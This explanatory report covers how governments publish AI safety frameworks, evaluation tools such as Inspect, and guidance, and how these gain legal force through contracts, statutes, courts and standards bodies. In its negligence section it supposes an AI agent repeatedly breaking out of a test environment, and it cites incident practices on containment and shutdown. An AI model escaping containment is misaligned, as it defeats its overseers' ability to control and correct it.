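# Public provision of AI safety standards, evaluation tools and implementation guidance

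## What governments publish on AI safety, and how it comes to bind firms

Government bodies in several countries publish documents and software, most of it free, to help firms test AI models and manage the risks of using them. Prominent examples are the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement agency without power to regulate firms; the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a state research body that tests advanced models; and the European Commission, which proposed the EU's AI Act and helps to enforce it. Almost none of the guidance and software they publish is binding when it is released. Some of it gains legal force later through contracts, statutes and the courts, which is partly why people disagree about whether governments should do this work.

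A ten-person company might build an appointment assistant for clinics on top of another firm's language model. A hospital considering the assistant would want evidence that it will not make up medical advice. Even if the company has no testing department, it needs an evaluation, which is a structured test of what an AI model can do or how it behaves. The UK AI Security Institute provides a free evaluation framework called Inspect, which runs tests on a model and records what the model did. Anyone with a recent version of the programming language Python can install it with a single command, given on the page for the September 2026 release, *inspect-ai 0.3.271* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026). The company supplies a set of questions with the answers it is looking for, and Inspect puts the questions to the model and scores the replies.

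Choosing the test questions is harder than running them. The company can use NIST AI 800-2, a free draft guideline that NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced in January 2026. A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. The draft has three parts, on setting the objective and picking benchmarks, on running the tests, and on analysing and reporting the results. NIST wrote it mainly for technical staff at firms that build, deploy or evaluate AI, and considers automated benchmarks particularly useful to organisations that, like this company, are short of time, expertise or resources. NIST also acknowledges that such tests cannot meet every objective, and neither it nor AISI will vouch for the company's score. A good score on two hundred medical questions, for example, would not show the hospital how the assistant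 behaves with a confused patient at the end of a long conversation.

### Five kinds of release

The two items in that example belong to a larger stock, which falls roughly into five kinds.

A risk framework sets out, for a whole organisation, who is responsible for AI, how staff find the risks and what they do about them. The best-known one is NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, released on 26 January 2023. Guidelines each deal with one task. Besides the benchmark draft, NIST opened a consultation in November 2026 with *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), on measuring how much more a person can do with a model's help than without it. ("SI", for super intelligence, is the current US administration's official term for AI in general.) A month earlier, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published *Key Practices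 for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which sets out ten practices for cases where an AI agent does something nobody told it to do. They run from preparing technical controls, through monitoring and shutdown, to notifying the government and the public.

Many of the American guidelines are drafts, so they may change after a firm adopts them. The comment period for the uplift document runs until 22 February 2027, and NIST (2026) closed its consultation on another testing framework, AI 200-2, only in October.

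Test software includes Inspect and a growing number of companion tools. AISI's releases include a library for experiments on controlling AI agents, a tool for reading agents' long transcripts, and a tool that stops a test once its estimate is precise enough.

Governments also publish test results, which firms can use when choosing a model to build on. In 2026 NIST's AI testing centre, now called CAISI, published assessments of several models from Chinese companies, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2. AISI found that these two models performed about as well on cybersecurity tasks as leading closed models, whose developers do not release the weights, from four to seven months earlier.

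Help services answer questions about the law. The European Commission launched one for the EU's AI Act in October 2025 (*Commission launches AI Act Service Desk and Single Information Platform*, 2025). Users can browse the Act, use a Compliance Checker to find out whether the Act imposes any duties on them, or send a question to a team that works with the Commission's AI Office. The Commission labels the checker a beta version and asks users to report problems (*EU AI Act Compliance Checker*).

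| Kind | Example | Who may use it | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk framework | NIST's AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 | Any organisation that designs, develops, deploys or evaluates AI | No US copyright in NIST employees' work; free reuse worldwide |
| Guideline | NIST's draft AI 800-2 on benchmark testing | Anyone; NIST wrote it for technical staff at developers, deployers and outside evaluators | As above |
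| Test software | AISI's Inspect | Anyone, including start-ups, academics, AI developers and foreign governments | MIT open-source licence |
| Test results | NIST's assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro | Anyone | As for NIST's other publications |
| Help service | European Commission's AI Act Service Desk | Anyone with a question about the AI Act | Public website; a visitor needs no licence |

### Licences, and what they leave to the user

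American and British documents are free for different legal reasons. Under section 105 of the US Copyright Act, works by federal employees carry no copyright inside the United States. Other countries may still recognise one, so NIST waives most of what it could claim there. NIST's *Copyright, Fair Use, and Licensing Statements* gives the public a royalty-free right to reprint the agency's technical publications anywhere in the world and to make new works from them. People who adapt its software must keep the notice that comes with it and mark what they changed; NIST also asks for an acknowledgement. Copyright can still apply to some NIST material. Congress lets the Secretary of Commerce hold copyright in certain collections of reference data, NIST can own the rights in a contractor's work if the contractor assigns them, and some NIST publications contain material by outside authors who keep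 their own rights.

The British state owns the copyright in what its employees write, so someone has to decide to share it. According to the UK AI Safety Institute's *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform* (2024), Michelle Donelan, then Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology, personally cleared the release of Inspect. The institute chose the MIT licence, which is common in open-source software. It lets anyone use the code, change it and sell products that include it, provided they keep the copyright and licence notice. Firms do not have to publish their changes or tell the institute what they find.

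Public bodies take on little responsibility for the tools they give away. The MIT licence disclaims all warranties. NIST provides its own software "as is", leaving the user to bear every risk, including the risk of breaking the law, and says nobody should use it where a failure could cause injury or damage property. NIST's terms are standard legal caution and do not apply to Inspect, which is not NIST's software.

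Three things limit how much governments can publish: other bodies own the copyright in the standards they write, firms share data on the understanding that it stays confidential, and some test material would help an attacker. Security documents therefore often carry a marking that shows how widely readers may share them. The October practices on AI incidents are marked "TLP:CLEAR", which allows unrestricted sharing.

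### The four functions of the NIST framework

Legislators and other governments' officials repeatedly refer to the AI Risk Management Framework, and its form explains some later disputes. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides the work into four functions (Govern, Map, Measure and Manage). These are divided into 19 categories and then into 72 short statements, each describing a result that an organisation should reach.

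Govern is about the organisation itself. Senior managers take responsibility for decisions about AI risk, staff know their roles and get training, and someone keeps an inventory of the AI systems in use. Govern also covers what happens when a supplier's model or data fails, which matters to the ten-person company because its whole product depends on another firm's model. NIST treats Govern as a permanent activity that runs through the other three functions.

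In Map, the organisation works out what the system is for and where it could do harm. It writes down the intended use, the people affected, the laws that apply, the limits of what the system knows and how humans will oversee it. It should then know enough to make an initial decision on whether to go ahead. The appointment assistant might fail at this point. If the company finds that patients will inevitably ask the assistant about symptoms, it may narrow the product before testing anything.

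Measure is the longest function, with 22 of the 72 statements, and it is the one that evaluation software supports. The organisation picks metrics for the risks it has mapped, starting with the most serious, and records the risks it cannot measure. It tests the system before release and regularly afterwards, in conditions similar to actual use. People other than the system's front-line developers take part in the assessment. The organisation also checks whether its measuring methods work.

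Under Manage, the organisation uses the results to decide how to handle each serious risk. It can reduce the risk, transfer it (to an insurer, say), avoid it by dropping the feature, or accept it. If it accepts a risk, it should document the remaining risk for downstream buyers and users. Somebody must also have the means and authority to switch the system off if it behaves in ways inconsistent with its intended use, and the organisation should have a plan for telling affected people about errors.

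NIST's framework sets no pass mark. Under the framework, for example, an organisation evaluates fairness and bias and documents the results, but no metric or acceptable level is specified. NIST states that the actions are not a checklist and that an organisation may select those that suit its needs and resources. A companion Playbook, also voluntary, suggests concrete steps, and "profiles" adapt the framework to particular settings. NIST released a profile for generative AI in July 2024 and started one for critical infrastructure in April 2026.

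This looseness lets a start-up and a bank use the same document. It also means that two firms can both truthfully report that they follow the framework after doing very different amounts of work. That hardly matters while the framework is only advice, but it matters more once a contract or a statute refers to it. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) now also opens with a notice that it is being revised on instructions from the White House.

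### How a voluntary document gains force

NIST's framework and guidelines are guidance, which here means a public body's non-binding explanation of how to do something or meet a legal duty. A standard is a document that sets out agreed requirements or methods, and it too is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. The main difference is that a standard usually comes from a standards body, which writes it by consensus. These bodies are usually private organisations with national members. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is the best known, and CEN and CENELEC do much of this work in Europe.

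The distinction between guidance and standards is less clear than those definitions suggest. NIST wrote its framework after holding workshops and publishing several drafts. It describes this process as consensus-driven, though the agency settled the text itself rather than putting it to a vote of members. NIST has also worked to get the framework's content into international standards. It publishes "crosswalks", tables that match parts of the framework to parts of other documents, and made one of the first for an ISO standard on AI risk management. Government guidance can therefore become a standard if the members of a standards body agree to adopt it.

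**A buyer can demand it.** The hospital in the example could write into its contract that the supplier must manage risks in line with the NIST framework. A supplier that then ignored the framework would break the contract, so the framework can bind firms without legislation. The state is the most powerful buyer. CAISI has signed a memorandum with the General Services Administration, which buys for US federal agencies, to support AI evaluation during procurement for USAi, a platform that gives those agencies access to AI models. NIST describes this as support for testing, not a requirement that vendors follow a particular NIST document. Still, a supplier that expects a federal customer to test its model has good reason to learn how the tester works.

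**A law can cite government guidance.** The Texas Business and Commerce Code's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), in force since January 2026, prohibits certain uses of AI, such as developing a system to encourage self-harm. The state's attorney general enforces it. But a firm is not liable if it discovers its own violation through an internal review while it "substantially complies" with the latest version of NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised framework. Lawyers call this a safe harbour, a rule that protects a firm from liability or penalty if it followed a named standard or framework.

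NIST's profile remains voluntary in Texas, but a firm that does not follow it gives up one possible defence. A single violation that the firm cannot cure carries a penalty of $80,000 to $200,000. Because the chapter refers to the "most recent version" of the profile, any rewrite by NIST changes the defence without a vote in the Texas legislature. The chapter does not define substantial compliance, and the profile was never a checklist, so a court may have to decide how much of it a firm must carry out to use the defence.

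The EU takes a more formal route. The Commission asks private European standards bodies to write a harmonised standard, which is a European standard that supports an EU law and is cited in the EU's Official Journal. CEN and CENELEC lead the drafting for the AI Act, as the Joint Research Centre explains in *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*. Once a standard is cited, a firm that follows it has a presumption of conformity, which means the authorities assume the firm meets the legal duties the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise. This rule is in Article 40 of the Act, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 40 Harmonised Standards and Standardisation Deliverables*. If a standard covers record-keeping but not human oversight, the firm must prove some other way that it meets the oversight duties.

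A firm may ignore the harmonised standard and use its own evidence to show that it meets the Act. But it then has to persuade the authorities, and following the voluntary standard may be the only option a small company can afford. Under Article 41, the Commission may adopt common specifications, which are its own technical rules, when suitable harmonised standards are missing, for example because no standards body accepted its request. Springlex's *Article 41 Common specifications* (2024) gives the article's 2024 wording. The EU has since amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

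A safe harbour and a presumption of conformity have different legal effects, though they can look alike to a compliance department. The Texas safe harbour spares a firm liability for a violation it has committed. The European presumption concerns whether the firm has broken the law at all, and an authority can still rebut it with evidence.

**A court can use government guidance to judge reasonable care.** Someone harmed by an AI system may sue the firm for negligence, and the court will then ask whether the firm took the care that a sensible firm in its position would have. Judges are rarely experts on language models, so a free and well-known government document about what careful firms do is an obvious source for either side to cite. Suppose an AI developer's agent breaks out of a test environment, the developer restarts it the next morning, and it breaks out again. The claimant's lawyer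 could cite the October practices, in which NIST, NSA and CISA advise firms to verify and strengthen containment before they let an agent resume. The court could still consider these practices even though they are voluntary.

The defendant could reasonably reply that these documents are weak evidence of what every competent firm does, because their publishers are unsure which practices are established. The three agencies describe their practices as a guide to "emerging approaches", and when NIST consulted on its benchmark guideline, it asked commenters which practices were already established and which were still emerging. This is also the least tested of the three routes for AI. The argument is familiar from other negligence cases, but no settled line of decisions yet applies it to NIST's AI documents. Texas has partly adopted this approach by statute. Its law presumes that a firm used reasonable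 care and lets the state rebut that presumption, but private individuals cannot sue under it.

If a free guidance document can become a contract term, a defence or a yardstick in court, it matters who writes it. There are three main positions on who should. The first is that governments should produce the tools and guidance themselves and give them away, since everyone needs them and no single firm has much reason to produce them for its rivals. The second is that the work belongs to standards bodies such as ISO and CEN-CENELEC, whose members reach agreement across countries and whose documents already have an established use in law. The third is that industry and private evaluators should lead, because they have the models, the staff and the freedom to revise a method within weeks. US policy leans towards the third, at least on paper. A 2026 NIST report refers to the country's "private sector-led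 approach" to standards, and the mission that the agency sets out in *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* includes helping industry develop voluntary standards, as well as producing the government's own guidelines and evaluations.

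## The case for free tools and standards from government

People who want governments to provide free testing tools usually make four claims. First, a good test method costs a lot to develop and almost nothing to copy. Second, each firm gains too little from the method to pay for it alone, so markets supply too few such methods. Third, buyers can compare results only if suppliers use the same method. Fourth, a government can supply the method without selling anything to the companies whose models it tests. The second claim matters most, because the other three would also hold for a tool that a company had already decided to make.

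### Costly to make, nearly free to copy

Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves no less for anyone else and the provider cannot easily keep people from using it. Paul Samuelson usually gets the credit for bringing the theory into modern economics, though its origins go back to John Stuart Mill and others, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods*. The economic historian Charles Kindleberger applied the idea to standards in "Standards as Public, Collective and Private Goods", a 1983 article reprinted in Edward Elgar's *The Economics of Standards*. As the title indicates, he did not claim that every standard is a public good.

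In *Standardization in Technology-Based Markets*, Tassey (1999), an economist at NIST, identifies the parts of an industry's technology that come closest to being public goods. He calls them "infratechnologies". These are the test methods, reference data and interface specifications that a whole industry uses to develop, make and sell its products. Chip making is the main example. A manufacturer has to check the width of a chip's conducting lines, which are far thinner than a hair. It calibrates its equipment against a small plate of lines that NIST has measured with a laser instrument, and NIST calibrates that instrument against the basic standard of length. Every chip maker can rely on the same chain of calibrations, and none gains an edge over its rivals by doing so. Tassey contrasts this with standards such as Microsoft's operating system, which made its owner rich because other companies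 had to make their products compatible with it.

Inspect, the AI Security Institute's (AISI) free evaluation framework, is a good example of an infratechnology. AISI's *Open sourcing our testing framework Inspect* lists support for writing prompts, letting a model use tools, holding multi-turn conversations and having one model grade another's answers. The ten-person company with the clinic assistant would otherwise have to program all of this itself, and letting it download Inspect adds almost nothing to AISI's costs.

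Test questions are a harder case. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) also treats a good benchmark as a public good, but in its model the benchmark becomes less useful over time. A question separates strong models from weaker ones only while it is about as hard as the best models can manage. Once all the models can answer it, it no longer distinguishes them. Publication speeds up the decline, because published questions get into training data and models can then recall the answers. In that sense one person's use leaves less for others, which weakens the claim that benchmarks are public goods. Somebody also has to keep paying for new questions, and few experts can write hard ones. The paper supports this with pay data from micro1, a company that supplies such experts and so has an interest in the conclusion. The premium people earned over their main jobs was about 28 percentage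 points higher for those doing the hardest quarter of tasks than for those doing the easiest quarter.

AI testing also has no reference standard comparable to the metre for length. Answers to medical questions, for example, are graded against the judgment of a particular group of doctors, and other doctors may disagree.

### Why no single firm pays

Suppose a testing framework costs $2 million to build and would be worth $300,000 to each of 20 firms. Its total value would be $6 million, three times the cost. But a firm that built it alone would lose $1.7 million, so no firm would build it.

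Esposito and Zhang make the same point in general terms. Let V′ be the value to everyone of a little more investment in a test, and C′ the cost of that investment. Society does best if investment continues until V′ = C′. A private producer captures only a fraction α of the value, so it stops earlier, where αV′ = C′. In the illustration, α is 0.05 for a firm that builds the framework for its own use. Tassey (2005), in *Underinvestment in Public Good Technologies*, lists such spillovers as one of four causes of underinvestment in research, along with complexity, timing, and economies of scale and scope, but concedes that economists define underinvestment poorly and seldom measure its effects.

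The 20 firms could split the cost. If each paid $100,000, each would gain a net $200,000. But a firm that stayed out while the others went ahead would get the software for free and gain $300,000. A consortium might still form, since seven firms would be enough to cover the cost at about $286,000 each, but every firm would rather be among the other thirteen. The members could solve this by keeping the software to themselves. Thirteen firms would then go without something that costs nothing to copy, losing $3.9 million of possible value.

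Companies do form consortia. In chip making, a single dominant company used to develop the standards for each new wafer size. When the industry moved to 300-millimetre wafers, Tassey writes, an international consortium took over because the risk had become too great for any one manufacturer. Companies also pay readily for measurement when they can keep the benefit. According to Tassey (2008), in *The Roles and Economic Impacts of Technology Infrastructure*, the US semiconductor supply chain spent $12 billion on measurement between 1996 and 2006 and gained $51 billion from it. The industry's trade association still wanted more government help, particularly from NIST, with measurements that companies could not yet make. Like the chip makers, the leading AI developers are few and rich and have similar needs, and industry groups such as MLCommons already build shared benchmarks. Hospitals and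 ten-person companies are much less likely to organise a consortium.

A vendor could also build the framework and sell it. If it charged each of the 20 firms $200,000, it would take in $4 million, twice what it spent. Software is easier to sell than the textbook public goods because a vendor can exclude people who don't pay. Even a vendor that can't exclude them may be able to make money. Essential Scholars (2023), in an account of the economist Ronald Coase's work, gives the example of broadcast radio, which anyone can pick up and advertisers pay for. Netscape gave away its web browser in the 1990s, hoping to profit from the software that people would reach through it. The illustration therefore shows only that no user will build the framework for itself, and a vendor might still build it.

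The case for free supply is stronger if the illustration also includes 100 small companies that would each gain $10,000 from the tool. If the vendor sets a single price of $10,000, all 120 customers will buy, but it will collect only $1.2 million, less than the tool's $2 million cost. It would earn more by charging close to $300,000 and selling only to the big firms. The small companies would then miss out on $1 million of benefits that would have cost almost nothing to provide. A vendor that charged small customers less, as many software companies do, would deliver some of these benefits. A free public tool would deliver all of them, but taxpayers, including those who never use AI, would have to pay the $2 million.

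### Crowding out, and what public measurement has returned

Free government tools may also drive out private ones. A start-up that sells evaluation software cannot compete on price with a free tool. If it leaves the market, the government has replaced private spending instead of adding to it, which economists call crowding out. Inspect's licence helps a little, since it allows vendors to build on the code and sell the result, but this is less useful to a vendor whose main product was the framework itself.

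The closest precedent for public AI tests is the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), which NIST started in 1992 for people who build search software. Until then, the largest collection commonly used for testing held about 12,000 documents, and researchers had no agreed way to compare their systems. NIST supplied about 750,000 documents, a set of queries, and human judgements of which documents were relevant to each query. Research groups ran their systems on the same material and met every year to discuss what had worked. According to NIST, IBM said that taking part had helped improve IBM's products.

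NIST later commissioned *Economic Impact Assessment of NIST's Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) Program*, in which Rowe, Wood and colleagues (2010) estimated that each dollar spent on TREC brought researchers between $3.35 and $5.07 in benefits. The higher figure extrapolates from the survey's respondents to other American organisations. The estimates come largely from asking researchers what TREC's resources were worth to them, in a survey with 93 respondents in the United States. People can easily overvalue something they received free. But the ratio also leaves out the benefit to the public of better search engines. Respondents credited TREC with 32% of the improvement in web search between 1999 and 2009. That is hard to reconcile with the view of Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, who told the team that TREC had mattered less for web search since the early 2000s, when its collections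 failed to keep up with the ones search companies were using.

TREC does not settle whether public provision crowds out private work, because NIST had nobody to displace. Rowe and colleagues found that no other organisation was working on these problems in the early 1990s. AI testing today has private suppliers, and an ordinary benefit-cost ratio cannot show whether they would have done the same work without public investment. A NIST planning report describes a "counterfactual" method for testing whether public investment produced a technology more efficiently than private investment would have. For AI standards, Lane (2026), in *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development*, written for NIST, notes that there is no formal or shared method even for measuring how developing standards affects innovation and trust.

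Supporters sometimes cite much higher returns than TREC's. NIST (2009), in a table that it later updated, lists 16 studies of its laboratory programmes with an average of $47 in benefits for every dollar of cost. Five results above 100 pull up the average, and the median is 8.5. NIST also chose projects that already seemed to have affected industry. One project, on controlling who can open which computer files, appears twice, with a ratio of 109 in 2001 and 249 in 2010, though the later study could count more years of use. Elsewhere NIST warns that its impact studies are not representative enough to generalise from, and in another planning report it criticises "widely divergent" assessments of similar projects.

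Tassey (2008) estimates that NIST's roughly 1,300 reference materials have produced $20 billion in benefits, assuming that each is worth as much on average as the sulfur samples. NIST sells 29 of these samples, which have a known sulfur content and are used by refineries, power stations and instrument makers to calibrate pollution equipment. One study valued their benefits at $441 million. But sulfur has the second-highest benefit-to-cost ratio in the table, so it is a poor basis for an average. For AI testing, TREC's return of three to five dollars per dollar spent is a better guide than 47 dollars, and is still decent if AI benchmarks last as long as TREC's did.

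### Comparable results and shared mistakes

The hospital might get two bids, one from a supplier reporting that its assistant handles 94% of test questions safely and one from a supplier reporting 88%. If each supplier wrote its own questions and scoring rule, the hospital can learn almost nothing from these figures about which assistant is safer. Tassey's 1999 paper describes this as a normal stage in a new technology's development. Early sellers use whatever test will persuade customers, imitators arrive with their own versions, and buyers spend more and more on finding out which one to trust. Tassey's later paper argues that the cost of building a different technical interface for each customer can put a small firm out of business. The clinic company would be in a similar position if every hospital demanded its own test.

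This is a good argument for having one method, whoever writes it. A standards body could supply it, as could a large developer if its rivals were willing to adopt it. The argument for government in particular is that others have left a gap. Lane cites a 2024 NIST finding that relatively few projects in the main international AI standards committee had focused on measurement, and that none covered monitoring the effects of AI systems on society after release. This argument will no longer apply if the committee fills that gap.

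A single method also spreads its mistakes to everyone. If 20 suppliers use the same automated scorer and it passes dangerous answers in Kiswahili, all 20 products look safe. If the suppliers had used several different scorers, conflicting results might have made the hospital suspicious. A similar weakness appeared in July 2025, when an international network of government AI institutes tested AI agents in several languages and its automated scoring was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, point out that the people best placed to notice such failures had the least control over the scoring tools. The network found and published the weakness, which a private supplier would have had less reason to do.

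Open code is the usual defence against flaws in a shared tool. Allaire (2024), who leads the development of Inspect, argues in *Case study* that outside researchers can check its methods and that contributions from other organisations make it more reliable than a tool built in isolation. That is plausible for programming errors, but open code helps less when a scorer misjudges Kiswahili, because a Kiswahili speaker has to read the answers and publishing the code does not ensure that one will. A correction also has to reach every user, including small companies still running last year's version. The risk is smaller with Inspect than with a fixed public benchmark, since each user supplies its own questions and a bad set of questions harms only the people who chose it.

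### A supplier that does not need the developers' money

A company that gains from a good score has a reason to influence the test. Esposito and Zhang explain that it can do this without falsifying anything, by having a say in which abilities the test covers, which failures it leaves out and when it drops an awkward question. The temptation grows as more depends on the score, such as permission to sell. Esposito and Zhang conclude that markets produce too few independent benchmarks and too many that favor the companies behind them. A private evaluator funded by developers' fees has a milder form of the same problem, because a strict test may lose it a customer.

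A tax-funded institute does not have to worry about losing customers. It still faces other pressures, including from politicians, and it depends on developers, who decide who gets access to their models and on what terms. Governments also want something in return for their free software. Allaire presents Inspect partly as a way for the institute to influence the standards and practices that others follow. Esposito and Zhang call for "public or quasi-public investment" without recommending a government monopoly, and they want the people who run a benchmark to be independent of the firms it ranks.

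### Countries without an institute of their own

Some writers extend the argument to the whole world. Gardels titled an essay about a meeting of Chinese and Western AI scientists in Venice *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, then used experience with climate change, nuclear safety and global health to examine whether the idea helps in practice. Providing safe AI is a much bigger task than providing test software, but the reasoning in the 20-firm example applies to governments as well. Britain pays for Inspect and gets only part of the benefit when the rest of the world uses it. If firms spend too little on shared tools for this reason, governments probably do too, and each has some reason to wait for another to pay.

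The savings could be large for countries with little money. *Safe AI Evaluation (2026)* argues that such countries should be able to run tests without building an environment from scratch. They could also reuse evidence that the environment's safety controls work, and focus on checking what differs locally.

Adan and colleagues are more cautious. They studied 12 African evaluation projects and the three joint exercises that the network of government institutes has published. In the July 2025 exercise, Kenya's institute wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, and translated test data into Kiswahili. But the records of the three exercises never show Kenya running a model itself. The institutes in charge did that, with their own scoring tools. The records don't show Canada running a model either, so poverty cannot be the whole explanation. They also don't show whether either country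 wanted a larger role.

Adan and colleagues rate only two of the African projects as highly independent, one by Sunbird AI in Uganda and a South African one called SAfriSenti. Both teams designed their own tests and controlled their own computing. Sunbird's study used only about 20 hours of processor time, which a foundation grant paid for. Free software avoids part of the problem with joint exercises, because Kenya can download Inspect and run it without asking Britain. Kenya would still need computing power, access to the models and staff whose jobs outlast a single grant.

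## The case for standards bodies, and the dispute over paywalls

Kenya can download Inspect without asking Britain, but it has no vote on what the UK AI Security Institute puts into the next version. It could vote on drafts at ISO, the international standards body, because its national standards body is a member. When an ISO committee votes on a draft, each national body that takes part has one vote. Supporters of standards bodies want AI safety rules to come from a process like this. The drawback is that the finished text usually costs money, sometimes even when a law gives it legal effect.

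### From proposal to published standard

ISO writes most of its AI standards with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), in a joint committee called SC 42. A national member usually proposes a new standard. The proposal needs support from two-thirds of the committee members that vote, and at least four or five must promise to send experts, which stops one country from launching a project that nobody else will work on. The experts form a working group and write a first draft. The committee then circulates a "committee draft", and the national members comment on particular clauses, normally with the wording they would prefer. The working group must deal with each comment, and there may be several rounds.

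ISO then sends the draft to all its members for a twelve-week enquiry. Before voting, national bodies can consult firms, universities, consumer groups and the public in their own countries. The draft passes if two-thirds of the committee members voting approve it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. If the working group then makes technical changes, the members vote again on a final text. ISO publishes the standard and reviews it within five years. It calls the result a consensus, meaning that no important group still firmly opposes the text on a substantial point, though some members may still dislike it.

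The European AI committee, CEN-CENELEC JTC 21, works in much the same way, but its main task is to write the harmonised standards for the AI Act. National bodies such as DIN in Germany and NEN in the Netherlands appoint most of the experts. Other groups can also take part. In July 2025, CEN and CENELEC reported that the European Trade Union Confederation was helping to develop two of the standards. After a public enquiry in the member countries, the national bodies hold a formal vote in which large countries' votes count for more. The CEN and CENELEC members, from 34 countries, must each adopt the approved text as a national standard and withdraw any conflicting standard. The Commission checks the text against its request before citing it in the Official Journal, and the presumption of conformity applies only after the citation.

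Suppose a draft required every supplier to test its system in all the languages its users speak. The ten-person company with the clinic assistant might object that the clinic's patients speak forty languages, while a patients' group would object just as strongly to testing in only one. The working group might settle on the languages the supplier says its product can handle, with a clear warning for speakers of other languages. Both sides could accept that, and an official drafting alone might not have thought of it. But such compromises take time. Harmonised standards took an average of 6.1 years from request to citation, according to a Commission figure for 2024 in CEN and CENELEC's *CEN CENELEC follow up to IMCO structured dialogue with EVP Séjourné*, and the AI Act standards are late.

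### ISO/IEC 42001 and its certificate

The best-known standard from SC 42 is ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023. It is a management system standard, like ISO 9001 for quality, so its requirements concern how an organisation runs its AI work. Senior managers must adopt an AI policy. Staff must assess the risks of the organisation's AI systems and, separately, how those systems could affect individuals and society. The organisation must then treat the risks, audit itself and correct what goes wrong.

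An annex lists 38 controls on matters such as data quality, event logs and the division of responsibility with suppliers. An organisation can leave a control out, but it must record the reason in a "statement of applicability". NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, by contrast, lets an organisation simply choose the actions that suit it.

Because ISO/IEC 42001 consists of requirements, an outsider can check whether a company meets them. ISO does not do this itself. A separate certification body reviews the company's documents, then visits to check that staff follow them. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a smaller audit each year. The hospital choosing between two suppliers could therefore ask for a certificate instead of relying on either supplier's word. NIST offers no comparable certification for its framework.

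The certificate still covers the company's management, not the assistant it sells. ISO/IEC 42001 sets no minimum test score, so a company could hold a certificate while its assistant sometimes made up medical advice, provided the company had assessed that risk, chosen its controls and kept working on the problem. The hospital would therefore want test results as well. The certificate also doesn't give a firm the presumption of conformity under the AI Act, for which JTC 21 has its own quality management standard, EN 18286.

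### Recognition, trade and independence

A certificate is also useful abroad. If the clinic company wants to sell in Germany and Japan, it can show buyers in both countries a document they recognise. Foreign buyers rarely accept a national guideline as readily, however good, because they had no part in writing it and may not trust the government that did.

World Trade Organization (WTO) rules strengthen this advantage. A government that regulates products has to base its technical rules on a relevant international standard, unless the standard would be ineffective or inappropriate for its purpose. Following the standard makes it harder for other countries to argue that the rules are an unnecessary barrier to trade. *Common Specifications*, a brief from Sweden's trade agency Kommerskollegium, cites the WTO rules as a problem for the Commission's fallback of writing technical rules itself.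 The agency doubts that such rules would have the openness and consensus of a harmonised standard, and it finds their relation to international standards unclear. The WTO argument is weaker for AI than for machinery, because the rules on technical barriers cover goods and many AI models are provided as online services.

The best argument for standards bodies at present may be their independence from any one government. NIST is revising its framework on instructions from the White House, and firms that built their procedures around the 2023 text can only wait for the result. No president or minister can rewrite ISO/IEC 42001 alone, because changes need votes from other countries' members, though this also makes a bad clause hard to remove. Standards bodies are still not free from all pressure, since governments and large companies stand behind their national members. The European Ombudsman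 has taken up a complaint about transparency and the mix of experts in JTC 21.

There is much less evidence that the standards work. Lane (2024), in *Towards an Approach for Evaluating the Impact of AI Standards*, cites NIST's finding that most standards bodies do not track the impact of a standard once they have finished it. Comparing certified firms with uncertified ones would not show whether a standard works, because firms that help to write a standard or adopt it early probably already differ from other firms. For example, a careful company may seek a certificate because it is careful.

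### The price of a standard

In 2025 ISO charged about 200 Swiss francs for ISO/IEC 42001, which is about 50 pages long, while NIST's framework is free. National bodies set their own prices for European standards, and the price of the same text varies widely. Estonia's standards body has long sold English versions for a fraction of what its German and British counterparts charge.

A price of 200 francs will not stop the clinic company from seeking certification, since the audit itself is likely to cost thousands. But one document is rarely enough. Standards often refer to other standards, new editions have to be bought again, and an ordinary licence may cover only one user. Ten documents at the ISO price would cost 2,000 francs, before any work on the product. The company may also have to buy a standard to find out whether it needs it.

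The price is a bigger obstacle for people who have nothing to sell, such as a patients' group that wants to know whether the assistant meets the rules. If the document has legal effect, there is also an objection of principle to charging even ten francs for it, because people should not have to pay to find out what the law is.

### Two judgments on free access

The EU Court of Justice accepted much of that objection on 5 March 2024, in case C-588/21 P. Public.Resource.Org, a nonprofit founded by the activist Carl Malamud, and another group, Right to Know, had asked the Commission in 2018 for four harmonised standards connected with the EU's toy safety and chemicals laws. The Commission refused, citing the standards bodies' copyright. The General Court upheld the refusal, and the two groups appealed.

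Verfassungsblog's *The Fall of The Great Paywall for EU Harmonised Standards* (2024), by Alexandru Soroiu, sets out the Court's reasoning. EU law gives people a right to see documents that EU institutions hold. An institution can refuse if disclosure would harm someone's commercial interests, including copyright, unless an overriding public interest requires disclosure. The Court found such an interest because harmonised standards are part of EU law. The Commission requests them, helps pay for them, supervises the work and decides whether to cite them. A firm may in theory prove compliance another way, but the Court recognised that this can be difficult or even impossible. The Court annulled the Commission's refusal because people must be able to read the rules that determine their rights and duties.

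The Court did not decide whether the EU must publish harmonised standards in full or only release them on request. It also saw no need to rule on the applicants' argument that the standards had no valid copyright. CEN and CENELEC concluded that their copyright was intact, while law firms that had helped the applicants predicted "a full reset of the European Standardisation System", according to Euronews (2024).

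Soroiu argues for the wider reading on both points, on the grounds that people should not have to file a request to see a rule they must obey, and that standards bodies can make access useless in practice if they still control copying. The wider reading fits the Court's reasoning better than its decision. A right to obtain a document does not normally include a right to republish it, and the Court could have ruled on copyright but did not.

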